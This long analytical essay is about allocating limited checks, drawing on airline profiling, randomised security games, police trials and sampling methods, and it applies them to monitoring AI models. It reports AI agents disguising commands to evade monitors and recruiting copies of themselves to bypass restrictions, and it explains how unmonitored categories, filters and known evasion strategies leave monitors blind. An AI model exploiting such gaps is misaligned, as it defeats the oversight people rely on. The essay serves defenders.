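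The objection is strongest against someone acting alone. If the terrorist in this example had an equally willing partner, and the profile judged each of them independently, the chance that at least one was unflagged would be 64%. The chance of a successful attack would be 51%, higher than without any trial. Martonosi and Barnett note that trials can also backfire on groups, but only with different numbers from those in this example.

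They also doubt that a group can always find someone the profile ignores. Chakrabarti and Strauss assume that a group has unlimited recruits and that the system judges each one separately. Real groups are small, and intelligence services may recognise that the members know each other. Even if the system did judge each member separately, a group of five would have only a 41% chance of including someone missed by a profile that flags 90% of terrorists.

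The trial is informative only if the rule has not changed by the time of the attack. Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that the CAPS profile stayed fixed for long periods, because the Justice Department certified it only periodically. By 2006, though, the government had planned one replacement for the system, dropped the name and started on another. Old trials also become less useful when an AI company retrains a classifier every few weeks, but a compiled program keeps the same unprotected functions until someone rebuilds it.

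The random searches also remain, so the attacker in the model still faces a 2% chance of a thorough search after any number of trials. An airport could raise that chance by using the profile to choose fewer of the 8% of passengers it searches thoroughly and choosing more of them at random.

The attacks of September 11, 2001 support the argument less than Chakrabarti and Strauss suggest. They cite reports that the hijackers rehearsed by taking the same flights in advance, and conclude that terrorists were already using the method. The rehearsals show that the hijackers tested security, but not that they tested for exemptions. According to Martonosi and Barnett, the system flagged six of the 19 hijackers, so the group evidently had not kept to members whom the profile ignored. It had little reason to, because extra scrutiny at the time did not look for the box cutters they carried and stopped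 none of them.

The two papers agree on where to spend money. Martonosi and Barnett approximate the chance of stopping an attacker as

basic detection rate + share of attackers flagged × extra detection from a thorough search

Their rough guesses of 20%, 50% and 30 percentage points give a total of 35%. Improving basic screening by five points adds five points to the total, if thorough searches improve equally, while improving the profile by five points adds only 1.5. Selecting the right passengers achieves little if the search is poor, and they also cite undercover tests in 2003 in which screening at 15 US airports repeatedly failed to detect weapons and explosives.

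### Whether real attackers search for exempt cases

Chakrabarti and Strauss describe an opponent who sets out to learn who is exempt. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) suggests that some people who misuse AI may behave similarly. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and reports that sophisticated and persistent actors "continuously test our safeguards".

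In the most methodical case, a Russian espionage group had AI agents test its malicious software against security products and rework it until the products no longer detected it. This was trial and error with visible results and almost no human effort. But the group was testing the products that protect its victims, and the case is not evidence that it looked for traffic that Anthropic leaves unchecked.

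Other criminals found gaps by searching in bulk. Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, as opportunists. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for access keys that developers had left in the code. An attacker who can search everything doesn't need to know how cases are selected for checks, because a large enough search will reach the unprotected ones anyway. As AI makes such searches cheaper, it matters less whether an attacker finds a gap deliberately or by luck.

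Some evidence suggests that exempt routes can stay open without anyone exploiting them. Anthropic later reviewed the eleven-month gap in its biology classifiers and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company also makes an economic argument, summarised by rud.is, about the agents it exempts from its classifiers. A criminal who could reliably hijack such agents would profit from free use of an expensive model for any purpose, yet no large scheme of this kind is known to have succeeded.

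All of this evidence is thin. Anthropic chose the cases in its threat report because they were notable, not because they were typical. A company can also report only the misuse it has noticed, so these accounts would omit anyone who found an unmonitored route and used it quietly. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had systematically probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. The probing was certainly deliberate, but ordinary attackers also look for any way in, so this evidence is ambiguous too.

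AI agents have also tried to get around checks. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its monitors had caught internal agents disguising commands to get past monitoring and using other copies of themselves to bypass restrictions. OpenAI saw no motive beyond finishing the task, and had not reported any real case of scheming or sabotage by then. An agent that improvises past an obstacle is much less worrying than one that works out over many runs where it isn't monitored.

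Public evidence suggests that more real misuse has come from people who kept trying than from people who knew which cases were exempt. That could change quickly if the exemptions became easy to learn, which is why companies disagree about how much to publish.

### How much to publish about coverage

When OpenAI announced that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, a reader asked in the discussion below the post whether it was wise to publish the figure. The reader worried that it could help a future model that knew it was being watched, could plan over long periods and wanted to avoid detection. The reader added that a model that capable might assume everything is monitored anyway, in which case publishing the figure does little harm.

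An OpenAI researcher answered that other labs seemed to be doing worse in the resources, coverage and capability of their monitoring, and that on balance it was more important to try to make monitoring an industry norm. This is a good argument, but it is easy to make with a figure of 99.9%, which makes the company look good and leaves little unmonitored traffic to exploit. A company that checks 0.2% of some traffic has more to fear from attackers and critics, so it is less likely to volunteer its figure, even though outsiders need it more.

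Anthropic published its low rates anyway. thezvi, who had been sceptical of the company's risk reports, was grateful for this one and called it a moderately positive update, assuming that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says it discloses its failures partly so that other developers will look for the same gaps. The Next Web reported in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so the disclosures had not yet had much visible effect.

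There is better evidence that disclosing an incident prompts others to act. Anthropic says OpenAI's July announcement prompted the review that uncovered break-ins by Anthropic's own models.

How much an attacker learns from a published checking policy depends on how the company selects cases. If it checks a random quarter of its agents' steps, an attacker who knows the rate still can't tell which steps will go unchecked. With a published fixed exemption, the attacker learns exactly which steps are never checked. Anthropic's published rates fall between these cases. Steps are chosen at random within each category of traffic, but the categories are fixed, and a step in the 0.2% category is 125 times less likely to be checked than one in the 25% category.

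Anthropic described specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version of its report, to keep the details out of search indexes and future models' training data. rud.is considers this reasonable but still a notable loss of transparency.

Computer security researchers often report a flaw privately and publish the details once it is fixed. Determina, for example, first told Microsoft about the animated-cursor flaw in private. This works less well for gaps in coverage, because a company may leave one open for years to save money. The details remain dangerous to publish while the gap is open, so outsiders do not know when to expect them.

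Secrecy also has a poor record of protecting these checks. The US government kept the CAPS profile secret, but that would not have stopped people from learning their own status. UC San Diego describes how researchers later bought a surplus airport body scanner on eBay and tested it in a laboratory. The authorities had evaluated the scanner in secret, and as a result it could not withstand attackers who study it and adapt. Hovav Shacham, one of the researchers, called for "rigorous, public, independent testing" to replace or supplement secret tests. The researchers also proposed changes to screening procedures that would reduce but not eliminate the scanner's blind spots.

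A company that redacts its public report can still show the full version to a few outsiders. METR (2026) received the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, and its published review covers both the company's argument and the redactions. METR has since also reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. Such a review gives readers an informed opinion on passages they cannot see, but they have to trust METR's judgement, and METR needs Anthropic's cooperation to see the material. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request an external review of the risk reports but had not done so for the August one.

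Redaction can also go further than security requires. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review the draft of the August report, with access to internal documents, Slack channels and code. The review objected that Anthropic had removed one incident entirely, even though it was among the most informative about the models' alignment and could have been described more abstractly. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair and published them, but left the incident out.

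## Choosing what to check on a fixed budget

A defender who cannot check everything has to decide which checks to pay for. The best choice depends on whether attackers react to it.

### Ranking cases by harm prevented per unit of cost

If attackers carry on as before whatever the defender does, the defender can estimate the value of each possible check:

harm prevented per unit of cost = (probability of harm × size of harm × recall) ÷ cost of the check

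The defender then works down the list from the highest value until the budget runs out. The table applies the formula to three kinds of action by an AI agent, using invented figures.

| Action | Chance that it is harmful | Harm | Recall | Cost per check | Harm prevented per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting data | 1 in 100,000 | $50,000 | 90% | $0.01 | $45 |
| Sending data out | 1 in 10,000 | $20,000 | 60% | $0.04 | $30 |
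| Editing a file | 1 in 10,000 | $500 | 80% | $0.01 | $4 |

Sending data out has the highest expected harm, $2 per action against 50 cents for a deletion, but it ranks second because the check costs more and misses more. If agents perform 10,000 actions of each kind a day and the budget is $300, the defender checks every deletion for $100, half of the outgoing data for $200, and none of the file edits. That prevents $10,500 of harm a day, compared with $9,000 if the defender spent the whole budget on outgoing data.

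The cost of a check should include its false alarms. If one harmless action in 1,000 sets off the check and each alarm takes $5 of a person's time, false alarms add half a cent to the cost of checking each action, which would cut the value of checking deletions by a third.

Several selection rules in use are simplified versions of this ranking. A cascade's threshold selects cases by probability alone, while ASAP, which removes slow memory checks, ranks checks by running time alone. Hua and colleagues (2025) studied how to combine several monitors within a fixed budget.

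The probability of harm is the hardest figure to obtain. Defenders usually estimate it from past attacks, but they have records only of the attacks someone noticed, mostly in places already being checked. If two kinds of traffic each receive 100 attacks, and the defender checks half of the first and 5% of the second with perfect recall, the defender will record 50 attacks of the first kind and five of the second. A ranking based on those counts would move even more of the budget to the first kind, and the next set of records would seem to confirm the decision.

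Dividing each count by coverage and recall corrects this, since 50 ÷ 0.5 and 5 ÷ 0.05 both give 100. The correction fails for traffic that nobody checks, because the count there is zero however many attacks occur. It is also unreliable for harms so rare that they have never happened.

Past attackers were also responding to past defences. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) summarises criticisms of a common formula that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence to get a risk score. The inputs are subjective, the factors depend on one another, and the score does not account for intelligent attackers who adapt. Weak protection attracts attacks, so a place's threat score changes as soon as the defender acts on the risk ranking.

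### When the attacker can see the policy

Suppose two streams of traffic are equal in size. A successful attack does 10 units of harm in the first stream and 4 in the second. The check catches every attack it examines, and the budget covers half of all traffic. The attacker learns what share of each stream the defender checks, then attacks where the expected harm is greatest.

| First stream checked | Second stream checked | Expected loss from an attack on the first | Expected loss from an attack on the second | Worst loss |
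|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 50% | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 71% | 29% | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The ranking would put the whole budget into the first stream, and the attacker would move to the second. An even split does worse still, because it leaves too much of the dangerous stream open. The best policy makes both streams equally attractive. If c is the share of the first stream that the defender checks, then

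10 × (1 − c) = 4 × c

so c is 10 ÷ 14, or about 71%. Checking more of either stream would take checks from the other and raise the worst loss.

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a policy and the other observes it before choosing. *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) gives a quick way to solve it for many targets. The defender adds coverage to the most attractive target until it is as attractive as the second, then adds coverage to both until they match the third, and so on. In the example, checking 60% of the first stream reduces its expected loss to 4. Splitting the remaining checks between the two streams so that their losses stay equal reduces each loss to 2.9.

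The method stops when the budget runs out or one target has full coverage. Any target that is still less attractive than the rest gets no coverage, because an attacker who sees the policy has no reason to choose it. A third stream with a harm of 2 would therefore go unchecked.

Kiekintveld and colleagues needed only one number per target, the probability that the defender covers it. Without this shortcut, a computer would have to consider every way of placing the patrols, and there are about 17 trillion ways to assign 10 patrols to 100 targets. They had in mind the US air marshals, who could ride on only a fraction of some 29,000 flights a day. Marshals also have to be in the right city for their next flight, a constraint that doesn't apply to software checks.

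If the check catches only 90% of the attacks it is applied to, the best policy changes to checking 76% of the first stream and 24% of the second, and the worst loss rises to 3.1. The calculation above also assumes that the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. If the attacker cares more about the second stream than the defender does, the defender has to check more of it to make the two streams equally attractive to the attacker.

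### Randomised checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using this method for road checkpoints in August 2007 and for dog patrols in the terminals that November. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes the software, ARMOR, which uses estimates of how likely a checkpoint on each road is to catch an attacker, how much damage an attack by that road could do, and how much different types of attacker would gain.

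The software then calculates a probability for each combination of checkpoints and uses those probabilities to pick one at random. For example, with two checkpoints and three roads, two of which lead to valuable targets, it might choose the two important roads 70% of the time and each of the other pairs 15% of the time. Each important road would then have a checkpoint 85% of the time, and the third road would have one 30% of the time.

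In the model, three dog teams scheduled this way protected the airport better than six teams assigned to terminals with equal probability. The comparison assumes that the estimated harms are correct and that attackers behave as modeled, so it provides little evidence about what happened at the airport.

Real attacks were too rare to show whether ARMOR worked. Taylor and colleagues, several of whom had worked on ARMOR, report that in January 2009, seven stops at ARMOR-scheduled checkpoints turned up firearms, including one vehicle with more than 20 guns. But nobody knows how many weapons got past the checkpoints, and the researchers had no access to the arrest statistics they needed for a comparison.

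Several things also changed at once when police adopted ARMOR. Before, they had staffed a single checkpoint, left it in place all day, and moved it through a fixed, repeating sequence. With ARMOR, they moved checkpoints during the day and staffed more of them because the security budget had grown. Any improvement could have come partly from the extra money. Pita and colleagues acknowledge that the deployment was not a controlled experiment. Switching the system on and off on different days would have helped isolate its effect, but Taylor and colleagues call this impractical at best and unethical at worst.

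They also consider deterrence generally impossible to measure directly, because it consists of attacks that did not happen. Security experts and senior police praised the system, and officers chose not to override its schedules, which is good evidence that it was workable but weaker evidence that it deterred anyone.

### Coast Guard patrols in Boston

The US Coast Guard has used a related system, PROTECT, in the port of Boston since April 2011. In *PROTECT*, An, Shieh and colleagues (2012) compared patrol records from before and after its introduction. Earlier patrols had peaked on one day of the week and almost stopped on another, and crews visited some valuable sites often on some days and seldom on others. With PROTECT, the weekly gap disappeared and the more valuable areas got consistently more visits. The Coast Guard also reports that the system eliminated the old patterns.

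This measures the schedule directly, but not its effect on attackers. To assess that effect, the Coast Guard relied on a team that posed as terrorists and judged that deterrence had improved. Crews also began to report illicit activity in the port, where no reports had been documented before, even though the number of boats had not increased. But the mock attackers had given crews better guidance on how to patrol at about the same time, so these changes can't be attributed to the schedule alone.

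PROTECT's users once suspected a fault because no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in 60 days. The software was choosing start times at random, and 60 draws from 24 hours will miss about two of the hours on average. People tend to expect random schedules to look more even than they do, which is a good reason to let software make the draw.

### Trials that measured the effect on offenders

The best evidence comes from offences common enough to be counted. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of drunk-driving checkpoints in the Indian state of Rajasthan. The main phase covered 183 police stations, and each station's chief ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. Some stations then held every checkpoint at the top-ranked place, others rotated at random among all three, and a control group held none.

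Rotating checkpoints reduced nighttime accidents by 17% and nighttime deaths by 25%. Fixed checkpoints, which follow the ranking, had no significant effect. Police at the fixed checkpoints caught fewer drunk drivers over time, while the number caught per night at rotating ones held steady. The accident records don't include which drivers had been drinking, but random assignment makes it unlikely that something else caused the difference.

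Spreading checks is not always better. Banerjee and colleagues used their data to simulate other campaigns. If drivers had begun with correct beliefs about how the police operate, the best campaign would have lasted only 20 days and put 90% of checkpoints on the most popular road, because drivers would have needed only a clear sign that a crackdown had started. Drivers actually began with little idea of what to expect, and a 100-day campaign was best because it convinced them that the police were checking every road.

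*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports a similar trial in Chile, where the government bans hake sales every September while the fish reproduce. Inspectors visited markets on either predictable or unpredictable schedules, and researchers sent people posing as shoppers to see who was still selling hake. Predictable inspections became less effective as vendors learned the schedule and moved their sales to other days.

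More frequent inspections also worked less well than occasional ones. Vendors learned something about how inspectors searched from each visit, and many took the hake off display but still sold it to customers who asked. Higher coverage had lowered recall, the share of attacks caught. The same could happen with any check whose results an attacker can see.

### A random minimum on every stream

The best policy in the security game leaves unattractive targets uncovered. As it stands, the game therefore does not support the common recommendation to give every case some chance of a check, however harmless its class seems. Taylor and colleagues cite a theoretical study that goes further, finding that leaving some targets open can help because it avoids driving attackers towards more valuable ones.

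The reason to check a minimum share of every stream is that the harm estimates may be wrong. Suppose a third stream of the same size, with an estimated harm of 2, is added to the two streams with harms of 10 and 4, and the number of checks stays the same. The best policy leaves the third stream unchecked and has a worst loss of 2.9. Checking 5% of the third stream raises the worst loss only slightly, to 3.0.

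If the third stream's true harm is 8, an attacker who knows this can expect to do 8 units of harm without the 5% minimum check rate and 7.6 with it. The minimum does little to limit the harm from a single attack, but it can reveal that the estimate was wrong. With perfect recall, it has about an even chance of catching at least one of 14 attacks. A minimum makes sense where attacks repeat and the defender can change the policy after the first catch.

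### Full coverage where harm cannot be undone

In the two-stream example, fully checking the more dangerous stream was a mistake because it raised the worst loss from 2.9 to 4. This increase shrinks as the gap between the harms grows. If the harms are 400 and 4, the best policy checks 99% of the first stream, so the simpler rule of checking all of it raises the worst loss very little.

Repeated attempts strengthen the argument. A defender who samples many attacks will probably catch one, but the attacker will probably also get one through. At 71% coverage, the chance that at least one of three attempts escapes the check is 64%. Even at 99% coverage, the chance exceeds 50% after 69 attempts. With stolen data or a released pathogen, one success may be enough. Repeated attempts don't raise the attacker's chance of a success if the first catch stops them for good, for example through an arrest,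 because an attacker whose first attempt fails can't make a second.

Full coverage helps only if the check runs before the action takes effect, and it does not make up for poor recall. With a harm of 400 and a recall of 90%, checking everything still leaves an expected loss of 40. The defender should then spend any further money on a better check, since raising recall to 95% would halve the loss. A first stage that uses little compute, like the probe in the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, can bring full coverage within budget.

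### Selecting by what an action can do

The Los Angeles and Boston systems based coverage on the value of the targets an attacker could reach. They did not predict which cars or boats belonged to attackers, although police at checkpoints looked more closely at vehicles that seemed suspicious.

Choosing what to check by sender is risky because an attacker can often change or borrow an identity, or recruit someone the rule doesn't select, as "Carnival Booth" argued about airline passengers. Suppose trusted and untrusted users send equal amounts of traffic, an attacker in either group could do 10 units of harm, and the budget covers checks on half the traffic. If the attacker can pass as trusted, checking 90% of untrusted traffic and 10% of trusted traffic leaves an expected loss of 9 units, while checking half of each leaves 5.

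An action's effects are much harder to disguise, because a command that deletes a database has to delete it at some point. But the harm may come after the action that enables it, as when an agent writes a script and runs it later, so the defender has to classify actions by what they could lead to. Information about the sender is also useful when it is hard to fake, such as long employment in a sensitive job. Anthropic's contractor platforms show how easily software can extend that trust to people who haven't earned it.

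### Keeping the draw secret but not the policy

At the 71% and 29% split, an attacker can expect to do 2.9 units of harm in either stream, so knowing the percentages doesn't help. The attacker would gain a lot from knowing which cases the defender will check today, so the defender needs to protect the random draw much more than the policy behind it.

Taylor and colleagues argue that television and newspaper coverage of ARMOR did not make it less effective, because the schedule already assumed that attackers would study it. Experts thought the publicity helped to deter attacks. Kiekintveld and colleagues argue that, in theory, committing to a fixed choice can hurt a defender, but a defender is never worse off for being able to commit to a random policy, provided attackers believe the commitment.

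A secret draw has to be unpredictable, and the defender has to make a new one before attackers can act on the last. The old checkpoints in Los Angeles met neither requirement. Their sequence repeated, so observers could predict future draws, and each checkpoint stayed in place all day, so anyone who saw it in the morning knew where it would be in the afternoon.

Publishing a checking policy is safe only if the policy was designed on the assumption that attackers would know it. If the policy exempts traffic in which an attack would do serious damage, publishing it is unsafe, and the better remedy is to change which traffic gets checked.

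### Whether attackers are so well informed

The main objection to security games is that few attackers study a defence closely enough to know the coverage of every target. Planning for the best-informed opponent wastes checks if most opponents are careless. In the two-stream example, if an attacker picks a stream at random, checking only the first stream limits expected harm to 2 units, compared with 2.9 under the 71% and 29% split. If an attacker always targets the more valuable stream, checking only that stream prevents all harm.

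Which policy is better depends on the mix of attackers. If uninformed attackers choose at random, the security-game policy is better once more than 43% of attackers are informed. If they always choose the more harmful stream, the threshold is 71%. A defender who faces mostly uninformed attackers could reasonably stay closer to the ranking.

An and colleagues built this doubt into PROTECT. Instead of assuming that the attacker always picks the best target, they used a model called quantal response, in which better targets are only more likely choices:

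chance of attacking target i = exp(λ × gain from target i) ÷ sum of exp(λ × gain) over all targets

When λ is zero, the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows, the choice becomes closer to perfectly rational. Coast Guard experts thought a broad range of values was plausible, and the researchers settled on 1.5. In simulations across the range they considered realistic, the resulting schedule did better than one designed for a perfectly rational attacker. It was also more robust when crews failed to carry out patrols as planned.

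Allowing for imperfect attackers may not change the policy much. With λ set to 1 in the two-stream example, the best split moves from 71% and 29% to about 75% and 25%, and the expected loss falls from 2.86 to 2.81.

The ARMOR researchers tested the assumption on people in a laboratory game about pirates guarding treasure. Their schedules beat uniform random ones even when the players could not observe the defence. But the players were not terrorists, and uniform randomisation is a weak baseline. The test did not show that the schedules would do better than a ranking when attackers are uninformed.

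The Rajasthan trial is stronger evidence against the argument, made by some criminologists, that police should concentrate on the worst places because offenders learn slowly. Banerjee and colleagues found that drunk drivers learned to avoid a fixed checkpoint within weeks, although they were ordinary people with no organisation behind them and had almost never met a sobriety checkpoint before. Surveyors who visited control stations on 925 nights saw only seven checkpoints. A defender should not count on determined attackers taking much longer to learn than these drivers did.

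## Measuring what the checks miss

To decide where to apply its checks, a defender has to know how many harmful cases get through now. It can't learn this from records of what the checks flagged. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 agent traces and reviewers confirm that 100 of them are harmful. The defender knows that one flag in ten is correct, but it doesn't know the monitor's recall, which is the share of all harmful traces that the monitor flags. Recall is 91% if the unflagged traces include ten harmful ones and 1% if they include 10,000, and the flagged traces would look the same in both cases.

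### Verification bias

In medical research, verification bias occurs when the patients who get a definitive test are mostly those who already tested positive on the test under study, and researchers don't account for this. For example, doctors usually recommend a prostate biopsy only if a man's PSA blood test is above some threshold, so they seldom learn which men below it have cancer.

In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) work through a hypothetical example in which 500 patients have a cancer scan.

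| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, so its recall appears to be 91%. But only one in ten patients with a normal scan had a biopsy, so the five cancers found in that group represent about 50. After adjusting for patients who weren't biopsied, whether their scans were normal or abnormal, the estimate is 67 detected cancers out of 117, a recall of 57%.

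The correction depends on only a handful of patients. If the biopsies had found two missed cancers instead of five, the corrected recall would be 77%, and with one it would be 87%. The correction also assumes that the 40 patients were typical of everyone with a normal scan. If their doctors sent them for a biopsy because of other symptoms, cancer was probably more common among them, which would make the estimate of 50 missed cancers too high.

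Verification bias is common even in studies by people trained to avoid it. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

Researchers can also get misleading results if they check everyone's diagnosis but use a more accurate test for people who tested positive. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, this makes the test under study look better at both finding disease and ruling it out. An AI company does something similar if people read the flagged transcripts and another model reads the rest, as in Anthropic's review of its contractor platforms. A harmful transcript that both models miss then counts as harmless.

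### A random sample of what passed

The basic method is to draw a random sample of the cases the check did not flag, including exempt cases, and have people read them in full. If x of the n sampled cases are harmful, the best estimate of the harmful share of unflagged cases is x ÷ n.

When harm is rare, the readers will usually find nothing, and the company then needs to know how much harm a clean sample leaves room for. If a share p of the unflagged cases is harmful, the chance that n random readings are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the p at which this chance falls to 5%:

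(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a company reads a random sample of 3,000 unflagged exchanges and finds none harmful, it can be 95% confident that fewer than one unflagged exchange in 1,000 is harmful. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Among 100 million unflagged exchanges, there could still be up to 100,000 misses. The true number may be zero, but the sample can't establish that.

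At five minutes each, 3,000 readings take 250 hours. Lowering the upper limit on misses from 100,000 to 100 would require three million readings that all found nothing, or about 125 years of full-time work for one person. On a public chatbot, the readers would also be looking through private conversations, almost all of them from people who had done nothing wrong.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that researchers had spent tens of hours reading transcripts by hand to check the models that monitored training and scored behavioural tests. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts at random, by text search or in other ways that didn't depend on a model's score, and saw few important misses. Anthropic did not give a count. If 200 of the transcripts had been random and all of them clean, the rule of three would still allow a miss rate of up to 1.5%. Reading on that scale can rule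 out a monitor that fails often, but it provides little evidence about rare failures.

A company can check a much larger sample if its expensive classifier reads the sample first and people review only what it flags. In Anthropic's cascade, the probe escalates 5.5% of traffic, so 94.5 million out of 100 million exchanges never reach the second-stage classifier. Sending that classifier a random 1% of those would add 945,000 exchanges to its workload, an increase of 17%. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, people would read about 945 flags. If none turned out to be harmful, the upper limit on misses would be about 300 in the 94.5 million.

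That limit applies only to harm that the expensive classifier can recognise. If the classifier catches half of some type of disguised attack, the limit for that type doubles to 600. If it never catches the type, a sample of any size provides no information about that type. The company therefore still needs people to read some of the exchanges that both classifiers passed.

### Reading more where the score is high

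Using a cheap probe's scores to choose the sample can find more harmful exchanges for the same number reviewed. Suppose 100 million unflagged exchanges include 10,000 harmful ones, with 8,000 among the million that scored highest, just below the threshold, and 2,000 scattered among the other 99 million.

A simple random sample of 3,000 would contain 0.3 harmful exchanges on average, and about three times out of four it would contain none. If readers instead take 2,000 from the top million and 1,000 from the rest, they should find about 16 in the top group. To estimate the total, they scale up each group separately:

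estimated misses = sum over groups of (exchanges in the group × share of the group's sample that is harmful)

For the top group, this gives 1,000,000 × 16 ÷ 2,000 = 8,000, with a 95% range from about 4,600 to 13,000. The readers also have 16 real misses to learn from. Scaling up each group separately is essential, because pooling the samples into 16 harmful exchanges in 3,000 would give an estimate of more than 500,000 misses.

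Stratifying, as statisticians call this, raises the upper limit on misses in the low-scoring group. The 1,000 readings from that group will almost certainly be clean, and by the rule of three, that result still allows up to 297,000 misses in the group. A clean simple random sample would have put the limit for all the traffic at 100,000. Well-disguised attacks are the most likely to get low scores, so a company worried about adaptive attackers shouldn't move too many of its readings to the top group.

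### When the readers make mistakes

If readers find no harmful cases in a sample of n exchanges, but would recognise only a share r of any they read, the upper limit on the miss rate rises from 3 ÷ n to 3 ÷ (n × r). For a sample of 3,000 and readers who recognise 70% of harmful cases, the limit is about 143,000 misses in 100 million exchanges instead of 100,000.

False alarms can distort the result far more. If readers wrongly mark one harmless exchange in 1,000 as harmful, a sample of 3,000 will produce three supposed misses even when there are none, and scaling these up suggests 100,000. When both error rates are known, a standard correction is

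true harmful share = (share marked harmful − f) ÷ (r − f)

where f is the readers' false-positive rate. For rare harms, f would have to be known very precisely, so it is easier to have a second person read everything that the first one marked. This removes most false alarms but does nothing about harmful cases that the first reader passed. The company can estimate those by mixing known harmful cases into the pile. It probably should, since attention fades when almost everything is harmless, as it did among the testers who approved Claude Code's permission prompts.

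### How lawyers test the discard pile

Lawyers have used this kind of sampling for years. In a large American lawsuit, each side may have to hand over every relevant document from a collection of millions. Software ranks the documents, people read the ones that seem likely relevant, and the rest go unread into a discard pile. The other side wants some assurance that the discard pile doesn't contain the evidence it asked for.

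Lawyers' impressions are a poor guide to how much their searches miss. In 1985 the information scientists David Blair and M. E. Maron published a study of a search system that lawyers had used on about 40,000 documents. The lawyers believed they were finding at least 75% of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron sampled documents that the searches had not retrieved, concentrating on parts of the collection likely to contain relevant ones, and estimated that the lawyers had found about 20%.

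The usual method today is an elusion test. Reviewers read a random sample of the discard pile, and the share that is relevant is called elusion. Suppose the lawyers found 40,000 relevant documents and discarded 900,000 unread. If 24 of 2,400 sampled documents are relevant, elusion is 1%, so the pile contains about 9,000 relevant documents. Recall is then 40,000 ÷ 49,000, or 82%, with a 95% range from about 75% to 87%.

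Elusion alone can mislead because it depends on how common relevant documents are. If the lawyers had found only 1,000 relevant documents, the same 1% elusion would mean a recall of 10%. Even if a sample of 2,400 contained no relevant documents, up to 1,125 could still have been missed, and recall could be as low as 47%. Harm is similarly rare in AI monitoring, so recall can be very poor even when elusion is close to zero.

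A well-known protocol from 2018, in a price-fixing case about broiler chickens, also tests the reviewers. An expert reads 500 documents the reviewers marked relevant, 500 they marked irrelevant and 2,000 the software excluded, without knowing which group each document came from. The resulting estimate of recall reflects both the reviewers' mistakes and the software's. The protocol also takes into account what kind of documents the review missed, because one decisive email can matter more than 1,000 routine ones.

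The legal method has limits that matter more for AI. Experienced lawyers often disagree about whether a document is relevant, so the estimate depends partly on who reads the sample. The sample also leaves out anything removed before the software ran, such as the files of employees whom nobody thought to include. A sample of AI traffic could similarly leave out a route to the model that is exempt from checks. The documents in a lawsuit already exist when the review begins, but attackers can change their methods after an AI company has measured its misses, so the company would have to repeat the test regularly.

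### Planted attacks

Random samples measure harm that has already happened. They reveal almost nothing about attacks that nobody has tried yet, so defenders also plant their own attacks and count how many their checks catch. Pistillo and colleagues give two precedents. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories have to process specimens for which the regulator knows the results but the laboratories don't.

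A planted attack has to go through every stage, because any stage can lose it. Suppose a company plants 100 attacks in its agents' traces. The monitor flags 90% of them, 50% of those survive the later filters, and reviewers escalate 80% of the ones they see:

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36

Of 100 attacks, the monitor misses ten, the filters discard 45 and the reviewers dismiss nine, so the company catches 36. If it published only the monitor's result, it would report a catch rate of 90%. Counting every stage also shows where improvement would help most. A perfect monitor would raise the overall catch rate only to 40%, while filters that kept 75% of the flagged attacks would raise it to 54%.

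This calculation leaves out coverage if the company plants attacks only in traffic the monitor reads. If the monitor reads a quarter of all traces, the company catches 9% of attacks overall. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose planting flaws across all agent activity, so that gaps in coverage count as misses.

The filters between a monitor and its reviewers are easy to neglect. Anthropic's monitor, which reads inputs and outputs, flagged every transcript in one set of synthetic dangerous behaviour. To test the filters, Anthropic put five transcripts from an internal exercise into one day's traffic, and the filters passed on four of them. With only five transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate is about 28% to 99%. Anthropic also changed the filters regularly without measuring the effect on recall. In two real incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers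 of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but neither reached a reviewer, probably because the filters concentrated on more dangerous kinds of behaviour.

Results also depend heavily on which attacks a company plants. Anthropic's output-only monitor flagged 96% of the attacks in one collection but 72% of a set of single synthetic outputs. On a hard benchmark, the monitor with access to inputs flagged 87% of the attacks in their original form and 63% when the transcripts were much longer. Against the best strategy a METR researcher devised, it flagged almost nothing. An average over all these tests would poorly predict how often a monitor would catch an attacker who knew that strategy, and nobody knows how likely such an attacker is.

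Pistillo and colleagues report that Apollo Research, where they work, has planted failures in real agent trajectories to test Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's equivalent for its Codex coding agent. They know of no comparable public test of the human reviewers at the end of the chain at either company. They also caution that people and models behave differently when they suspect a test, so results from planted failures probably overstate how often real failures are caught.

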